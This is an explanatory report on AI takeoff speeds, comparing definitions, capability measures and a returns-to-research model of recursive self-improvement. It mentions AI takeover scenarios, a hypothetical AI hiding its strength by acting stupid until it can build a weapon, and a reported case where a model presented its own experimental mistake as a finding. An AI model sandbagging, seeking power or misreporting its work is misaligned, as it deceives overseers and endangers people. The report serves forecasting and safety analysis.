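# Gradual, medium-speed and very fast AI takeoff: how the three differ and what evidence would tell them apart

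## What an AI takeoff is and how its speed is measured

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches skilled people to AI that far exceeds the best human experts. Takeoff speed refers to how long that transition takes. Researchers have argued about it since at least 2007, and their estimates range from hours to centuries. For convenience, this report divides that range into gradual, medium-speed and very fast takeoffs.

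Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much time people have to react. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the consequences. In a fast takeoff, people have little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where it is too late to respond. Safety researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, which is probably when their work is most valuable. Rivals also have less time to catch up, so one company or state is more likely to gain an overwhelming lead.

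### Where a takeoff starts and ends

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from the first roughly human-level system to a "strongly superintelligent" one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that he meant a system with an intellect vastly greater than all of present humanity's combined. Most writers now use a lower threshold, such as AI that clearly outperforms the top experts in every kind of mental work.

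The start of a takeoff is harder to define. One candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as an AI system or a collection of them that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. That covers anything a person could do remotely, plus the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as diagnosing a leak but not repairing the pipe. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a lower bar, which is that AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This leaves out dealing with other people and the greater part of most real jobs. Mollick says that Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, "almost" meets this bar. "Jagged" in the title means that a model can be brilliant at one task and fall well short of a person at a similar one.

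AI's abilities looked very uneven in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's own command of some of the mathematics.

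In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the group's own office work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same test, which graded models on the points a manager would check in a human colleague's work. The leading models satisfied 65% of these points, and did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that required judgment. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

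(One caution about "none". Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. A test that sheds the tasks AI can do will keep finding tasks that AI can't.)

Results on freelance work show a similar pattern and are less affected by that problem. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began, while Fable 5, a predecessor of the models above, succeeded on 15.8%.

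There is no good answer to whether AI had reached human level by November 2026. The researcher Tobias Baumann raised this objection to definitions based on thresholds, since AI passes people in some domains long before others and so doesn't draw level on any single date. It is also unclear what to conclude from the Riemann proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* sets out two readings. The proof may show that superintelligence is close, or the talent behind it may not reach far beyond mathematics and code, leaving models that can settle the hardest theorems but still struggle to plan a wedding. Even in the second case, progress could be rapid, because improving an AI model is itself largely a matter of mathematics and code.

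Davidson replaces the single starting point with a sliding scale, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020, so if proofreading brought in 1% of all pay for cognitive work, it counts for 1%. "Readily" means that a business could profitably adapt its routines to the AI within a year. Takeoff is then measured as the number of years the share takes to rise from, say, 20% to 100%, which puts AGI at the end of takeoff rather than the start. Nobody can measure this share directly, as Davidson admits, and the weights produce some odd results. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would barely raise the share, because hardly anyone earns a living by proving theorems. Still, the scale makes it possible to estimate how fast AI is progressing without identifying a single moment when takeoff begins.

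### Speed and date

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter TheZvi that people who disagree about timelines often have different milestones in mind: an AI that can take over AI research, one that can do all white-collar work, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two milestones, regardless of when they occur.

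In two hypothetical histories, AI can do 10% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and 100% in year 10. In the steady history, the share rises by nine percentage points every year. In the late history, it rises by one point a year to 19% in year 9, then by 81 points in the final year. A forecaster who predicted in year 0 that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in ten years would be right in both, but going from 20% to 100% takes almost nine years in the steady history and just under one in the late history. In year 5, people in the steady history have AI that can do 55% of cognitive tasks, and they have presumably been debating it for some time. People in the late history have seen the share rise only from 10% to 15%, and might reasonably think the subject is overblown.

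The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the starting threshold. If we measure from 50% instead of 20%, the steady takeoff lasts about five and a half years instead of nearly nine, although the events are the same. Many disagreements about takeoff speed are likewise about how to measure it.

Date and speed are also linked in practice. Davidson notes that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, AGI arrives later if takeoff is faster. This is because useful but limited systems speed up AGI research for years in a slow takeoff, but arrive too late to help much in a fast one.

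### Abilities and effects

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI's effects on the world grow. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation, caution or a shortage of equipment could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Adoption could also speed up as AI improves, in which case its effects would grow faster than its abilities. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its makers never intended) seizes power by force.

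Epoch's office test suggests a more everyday reason why AI's ability and its effects could grow at different rates. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it saves less than 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues expect businesses to hand over a task when the AI's output becomes acceptable. Ability could therefore rise smoothly for a long time with modest effects, and the effects could then increase suddenly.

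The usual measure of AI's impact is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. GDP is a poor early warning because AI could have dangerous abilities well before they affect national accounts. It can also badly understate how capable AI is, because production needs physical inputs too, such as bricks for houses. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises GDP only about fourfold until technology improves or the stock of machines and buildings grows.

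### What drives AI progress

Five inputs do most of the work: chips, money, algorithms, data and researchers. Money buys computing power, better chips give more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms get more ability out of each operation. These three multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × software efficiency

Suppose a company doubles its spending, new chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and new algorithms reach the old result with a third of the computation. The company's physical computing power has tripled, but its effective compute has grown ninefold. A company with no new chips can still gain effective compute through software alone.

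Data fit the formula less neatly. Analysts often count better training data as software efficiency, since from outside both appear as more ability per operation. Researchers contribute indirectly, by producing the algorithms, and they need computing power for their experiments. AI now does part of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the testing organisation METR, after weeks with Anthropic's internal data, judged that AI's help explained much of a rough doubling in the company's pace.

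Chips also matter once a model exists, because they limit how many copies can run. Davidson distinguishes AI that can do a task from AI that could replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, a model that writes excellent emails could replace them all only if there were enough chips for it to write a billion a day.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced one of the two main measures used in the debate, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used a 50% success rate and found a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a leading model that year.

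The procedure, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lays out, begins with people. Skilled humans do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR times them. Each model then attempts each task about eight times. A statistical fit relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In one simple form, where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon:

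chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon. With β equal to 1, the formula gives a one-hour horizon at 80% for a model with a four-hour horizon at 50%. Neither figure is the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter.

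Hours are attractive as a measure because they are easy to grasp, but "a four-hour horizon" can be mistaken for a fact about work in general. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. They were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using it. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. The error bars had historically been a factor of two in each direction, and they were widening because few tasks were left that the best models could not do. The difficulty remains. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

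### The capabilities index

The other yardstick avoids running out of tasks by pooling many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the method. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the model's expected score is:

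expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The units are a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October 2026, level with Fable 5.1 and just behind the leaders. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which uses Epoch's code but mostly private benchmarks. Its scores do not correspond to the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains.

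A single number summarizes AI capability surprisingly well. Models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension dominates the data. But a high score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. The two models at the top of the index were among the six that missed Epoch's staff standard in Hong's November test. A single scale also works poorly for comparing people with models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models fits both tests.

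A deeper objection, which Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI ability has units known to be equal along the whole scale. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on an AI index is as large as the step from 150 to 160. Suppose a model family scores 130, 140, 150 and 160 in successive years, which looks like steady progress. If we relabel the scale so that every ten points is a doubling, the same four models score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which looks like an explosion. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and ranking is most of what benchmarks can establish.

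This makes takeoff speed harder to measure, but not impossible. A sudden break in the trend would still show up after any smooth change of units, because the change stretches the scale by the same amount just before the break and just after it. So Lewis's argument is compatible with the claim in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that its method can detect rapid accelerations. But a different choice of units could straighten out a gentle bend over several years. The time horizon has the same weakness even though it is measured in hours, because going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks.

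Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a candidate measure of capability that needs no benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, and it helps forecast how strong a model will be at that stage. But it doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science problems and coding.

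## Three regimes and the competing ways to define them

Four definitions of takeoff speed are in common use. People devised them to answer different questions, so those using different definitions often classify the same history differently. For example, two people who expect the same events can disagree about whether to call them a slow takeoff because one is counting months and the other is looking at economic growth.

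### Clock time

Bostrom's definition is the simplest. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about what people could do in that time. Over decades, governments can react to AI as it develops, and engineers can test a series of slightly stronger systems without risking everything on any one of them. In a takeoff of a few hours, the outcome depends almost entirely on what happens inside the one project that has the system.

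The categories leave gaps (a three-week takeoff is neither fast nor moderate), but the bigger problem is that most current disagreement falls within the moderate one. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson gave a probability of about 10% to a takeoff of under three months and about 80% to one of under ten years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. That leaves about 70% between three months and ten years, although Davidson was timing a somewhat different interval from Bostrom's. Bostrom's scheme calls nearly all of that range moderate, even though people with four months to respond would be in a very different position from people with nine years.

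Some writers object to measuring takeoff speed in calendar time at all. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues for measuring it by how much useful work people do on AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) during the takeoff. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, four days of work would equal more than a year's work at the old rate. Baumann similarly suggests adjusting time for the pace of economic growth or social change.

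This seems right in principle but very hard to use. Nobody has a good unit for alignment work, and a hundredfold speed-up in programming wouldn't help a legislature pass laws faster. Calendar time is a crude measure of how much people can do in response, but everyone interprets it the same way.

### Doublings of world output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the world economy, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains for general readers. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. If the two periods could overlap, nearly any takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending then, unless it was shrinking beforehand.

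World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Even Christiano's slow takeoff includes a doubling in four years, which takes growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate.

Christiano asked what the world would be like when extremely powerful AI first arrived. If takeoff is slow in this sense, the world will already be changing very fast by then, and governments will presumably be aware of it. The argument for expecting this is that anyone who can build extremely powerful AI could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still be worth a lot of money.

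Output might also never double in a year, an outcome that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels "no takeoff". The label concerns only the economy, and AI could far exceed the best human experts without output ever growing that fast.

### The case against GDP

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects a very fast takeoff, thinks Christiano's test measures the wrong thing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online exchange, his main forecast is that the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. The economy would then never double in four years, or in one year unless we count whatever the AI does with the solar system afterwards.

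Yudkowsky argues that useful AI would leave little trace in economic output because regulation holds the economy back more than any shortage of ingenuity. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, and the long wait is for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing. Limited AI would meet similar barriers everywhere, but an AI strong enough to take over wouldn't need anyone's permission. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI might hide its strength. If its IQ were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan would be to act stupid for a year. Economic growth would then look disappointing just before the catastrophe.

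Christiano doubts that every country would keep AI out. Even if some did, AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment in the others. Christiano also applies the argument about slightly worse machines to the catastrophe itself. If one system could improve itself to world-ending strength in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached that strength first. But Christiano concedes that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research for a time, and then one day start.

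Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on an indicator to watch. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky accepted that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a different objection. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, and thinks it could come years before economic growth picks up. To transform an economy, firms have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political control might take less time. A single very clever system might be enough for it, even if the system cost a million dollars a day to run and was far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Kokotajlo compares this to European expansion. European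 states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but the growth of world output really picked up only around 1850.

Christiano replied that growth had already picked up by 1700 in the leading countries. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output in that period, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, which was very fast for the time. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better gauge than the world's, but kept the rest of his argument. Like him, I think the historical example is weaker than it first looks, but what makes AI dangerous and what makes it profitable could still arrive years apart.

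GDP is also a weak measure because a thousandfold difference in what AI can do may barely change it. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest. A basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50.

Ajeya Cotra suggests another real-world measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, it measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year. This is closer to what people fear, since a six-month lead in AI could amount to a lead of centuries in weapons. But it may give very little warning, because in the fast takeoff Cotra describes, physical technology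 hardly improves while AI is rapidly improving its own software, and then advances by centuries in months or less.

### The share of tasks

Davidson avoids many of these problems by measuring the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100%. This measure counts what AI could do, whether or not people let it. The starting point is already a large amount of work, which Davidson values at about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers. Davidson starts the measure well before AGI to model the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which will probably have begun by then.

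The one-year limit built into "readily" matters because companies usually take decades to reorganise around a new technology. AI that could take over a fifth of office work, but only after ten years of reorganisation, hasn't reached the 20% mark. The mark therefore comes fairly late, when AI can slot into jobs designed for people, which shortens the distance left to 100%.

The same forecast can also imply different takeoff speeds, depending on which tasks the definition counts. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. He put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 25% when counting all cognitive tasks, and about 10% when counting only the tasks in AI research.

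A fixed list of tasks can also become outdated. Davidson suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that were nowhere near able to do the rest. Measured against a list from 1700, automation would have passed 20% long ago and still be far from 100%. AI could likewise reach 20% of today's tasks by methods that never get close to 100%, and the definition would then count a takeoff as having started when none was under way.

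Davidson's interval ends at AGI, roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson estimates the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and guesses that it would take less than a year. A reader could therefore correctly cite Davidson's work for a takeoff of about three years or of a few months, depending on which interval they call takeoff.

### Smooth progress and jumps

The remaining definition is based on whether progress follows its earlier trend or leaps ahead of it, regardless of how long takeoff lasts. If progress follows a smooth trend, people have some chance of anticipating it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If chess programs gain 50 rating points a year and a new one is suddenly 600 points better, that is a leap of about twelve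 years. Davidson counts a single leap of more than ten years as substantial, and gave about a 6% chance of one around the human level. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a large leap is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such leaps are very rare.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nothing like 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies are trying as hard as they can to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but only because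 the boss had overlooked something obvious for years.

This answer weakens the example but doesn't refute it. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the human brain shows that a modest change in design can make an enormous range of abilities possible, and AI researchers might come across a change like that. They are less likely to leave it unused once they can see it.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what we plot. In another example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. This growth is regular, but its consequences jump from a minor paper when IQ rises from 5 to 15 to a change in everything when it rises from 66 to 200. The choice of past trend also matters, because anyone who extrapolated from the growth of the 1700s would have been badly wrong about the 1800s.

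Older writing uses "hard takeoff" or "foom" for a very rapid rise, usually with the claim that a single system gets far ahead of the rest of the world. That claim is separate from speed. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, denied that any one project would get that far ahead. But he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

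### The working definitions

This report defines the three regimes by calendar time, as Bostrom does, because the time left to respond is the main reason to care about takeoff speed. It divides the middle of Bostrom's scale, where many scenarios fall, among the three regimes and pairs each with a likely cause.

- A gradual takeoff lasts more than about five years. Its main driver is AI spreading through the economy task by task.
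- A medium-speed takeoff lasts about one to five years. Its main driver is heavy spending on chips, experiments and AI labour.
- A very fast takeoff lasts less than about a year. Its main driver is AI improving the software of its successors.

These definitions measure the time from when AI roughly matches skilled people to when it is far beyond the best human experts. They therefore describe capability takeoff, regardless of what the economy is doing. The one-year and five-year boundaries are conventions, and forecasters also use other boundaries.

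A takeoff's duration and driver don't always match. AI might take over the improvement of its own software and still need three years to get far beyond human experts, because each advance was harder than the last. We name takeoffs by duration, so this would be a medium-speed takeoff with an unusual driver. How often duration and driver match depends on how quickly research effort turns into better AI, which Bostrom expressed as an equation.

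### Hard cases

AI progress can be smooth and still very fast. An Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's report compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no spot on its face is much higher than the spot a millimetre away. Even assuming no jumps, Davidson gave a probability of about 15% to AI going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year. The working definitions measure a later period, which starts at about human level, but progress in that period could be equally smooth and steep. If it lasted eight months, the takeoff would be very fast even if the curve were smooth.

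AI capability can also grow much faster than its economic effects. Suppose AI goes from matching skilled people to far surpassing the best experts in eight months, but the law confines it to a few laboratories and world output keeps growing at 3% a year for a decade. Capability takeoff would have been very fast, but impact takeoff would have barely begun. Christiano's test can't be applied until output first doubles in a year, so for that whole decade nobody could use it to say whether takeoff had been slow or fast. Davidson expected a milder gap of this kind if AI turns out to be aligned, with AI taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, and businesses taking about ten to use it for nearly all of them.

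Most confusingly, AI can matter sooner in a "slow" takeoff. Suppose AGI needs twenty years of research without help from AI. In one world, useful AI arrives after ten years and doubles the pace, so the remaining ten years of work take five and AGI arrives in year 15. In another, AI doesn't help until the very end, and AGI arrives in year 20. Takeoff is slower in the first world, but both AGI and AI's effects on people's lives come earlier. In Davidson's model, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a takeoff that is two years shorter ends three years later.

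*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes this complaint and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" and assume takeoff is far off. Yudkowsky objects to the idea that slow takeoff means earlier effects, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one. Both points can be true, since the example above holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff often think AGI is harder to build.

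A takeoff can also change regime partway through. AI might match skilled people, improve for three years at a rate set by how many chips companies can buy, then take over the research and cover the remaining distance in two months. The total of three years and two months makes this a medium-speed takeoff, but the pace of the first three years would be a poor guide to the last two months. It is better to describe the two stretches separately, as a medium-speed one followed by a very fast one. Bostrom's "crossover" is a natural place to divide them. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on his book, describes it as the point at which most of the inputs to further improvement start to come from the AI itself.

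A takeoff that is slow by the doubling test can still end up fast in the ordinary sense. Christiano suggests that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

### One history under each definition

In one hypothetical history, AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year 1, and by the end of year 4 it can do all of them about as well as skilled people. Over the next nine months, it improves the software of its successors, using nearly the same stock of chips, and becomes far more capable than the best human experts. Nine months after that, it exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. No single advance in this history equals more than two years of earlier progress.

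The economy lags behind. World output grows by 3% a year through year 4, then by 5%, 8% and 30% in the next three years, and doubles in year 8. Over years 4 to 7 it grows by about 52% in total, so there is no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling.

| Definition | What it measures in this history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time (Bostrom) | 18 months from human level to an intellect greater than all of humanity's | Moderate |
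| World output (Christiano) | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it | Fast |
| Share of tasks (Davidson) | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Four years |
| Continuity | Largest single advance worth two years of earlier progress | Smooth, with no substantial jump |
| Working definition | Nine months from human level to far beyond the best experts, through better software | Very fast |

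## The feedback equation that separates the regimes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the AI improves. The speed of takeoff then depends on how recalcitrance changes as this happens.

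Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance never changes, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, the increases in effort and recalcitrance cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the one before.

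Bostrom gave some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. One was that a new human-level system could quickly read the whole internet and learn a great deal from it. That argument is weaker now, because language models train on most of the internet before reaching human level, so they have already made that gain. The equation doesn't depend on this example. Its main weakness is that nobody has a unit for either optimization power or recalcitrance, so nobody can put numbers into it.

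### The version with numbers

Economists who study innovation have a similar equation whose terms are easier to measure. Let A be software efficiency, so that A = 2 means getting the same result from half the computation. Let I be cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model says that

A = I^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, it makes software about 41% more efficient.

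While people do the research, input grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI takes over all of the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to software efficiency, A.

We can then compare one doubling of A with the next. Doubling A requires multiplying cumulative input by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

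2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The same result in calculus, with k as a constant, is

dI/dt = kA, so dA/dt = rk × A^(2 − 1/r)

and the growth rate of A, which is dA/dt divided by A, is rk × A^(1 − 1/r).

Everything depends on whether r is above or below 1:

- If r is less than 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as software improves. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
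- If r equals 1, the growth rate is constant and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If r is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date.

That date is the mathematical singularity. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the singularity only means that the equation must stop being true before then.

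In Bostrom's terms, optimization power is kA and recalcitrance is A^(1/r − 1)/r. Recalcitrance falls as software improves if r is above 1 and rises if r is below 1.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. With r = 0.7, machines keep designing better machines forever, but each improvement takes longer than the last. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues had already re-examined Good's claim with a growth model. A single returns-to-scale parameter in that model determines whether an explosion follows, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains.

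### Worked doubling times

Suppose software efficiency first doubles four months after AI takes over the research. The table shows what follows for four values of r. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings in total | Mathematical singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 13 months | About 18 years | Never |
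| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 25 months | After about 37 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 month | 13 months | After about 14 months |

Raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 here shortens the time from 18 years to two. The difference would be hard to see at the start, because with r = 1.2 the second doubling arrives only about two weeks sooner than with r = 1, and nobody can measure software efficiency that precisely.

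Which regime these numbers imply also depends on how much more efficient software must become to get from human level to far beyond the best experts, and nobody knows how much that is. If it must become a thousand times more efficient, r = 0.7 gives a gradual takeoff and the other three values give a medium-speed one, although r = 2 just misses the one-year limit for a very fast takeoff. If five doublings are enough, the takeoff lasts 11 months at r = 2, 16 months at r = 1.2, 20 months at r = 1 and a little over three years at r = 0.7. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, but the takeoff is not necessarily very fast.

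The table also leaves out crowding. A hundred researchers working at the same time get less done than one researcher working for a hundred times as long, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If a hundred times as many researchers get only ten times as much done, the exponent in the doubling formula is half as large for a given r, and with r = 1.2 the singularity moves from 37 months away to about 71. As long as the estimate of r already allows for crowding, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the acceleration above it and the slowdown below it are more gradual.

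### Starting speed and distance to the limits

The value of r determines the shape of the curve. The length of the takeoff in months depends just as much on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits.

The four-month first doubling was only an example. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, assumes that software efficiency has been doubling about every three months. It estimates that AI able to do all AI research would at first speed this up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days.

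With an 11-day first doubling and r = 0.7, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about 20 months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. With a four-month first doubling and r = 1.2, the same gain takes 25 months, although the doublings keep getting faster. The second process would eventually overtake the first, but people living through the first might not care, since AI would already have changed a great deal by then.

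Software efficiency has a ceiling, because no program can do useful work without computation. Forethought's model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, which is a millionfold improvement. Then r falls by 0.06 each time and drops below 1 after four doublings. The fifth doubling is the shortest, and each one after it takes longer, so progress stops accelerating when software is 32 times as efficient and still has 15 doublings to go. The rule is a guess, as the paper says, and r might instead stay high until the ceiling is close.

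Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for an acceleration to end early, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can only improve one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation that process uses, training still needs half as much as before, so overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. Such a stall seems fairly likely at some point, because AI is better at improving code that a computer can test quickly than at, say, choosing a new model design that takes a large training run to check.

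Training time could also slow the acceleration. With r = 2 and a four-month first doubling, the tenth doubling takes about five days, but training a new model can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that better algorithms also make training faster. That removes the delay only if researchers use some of their gains to shorten training runs, which leaves less for making the models more capable.

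### When experiments run short

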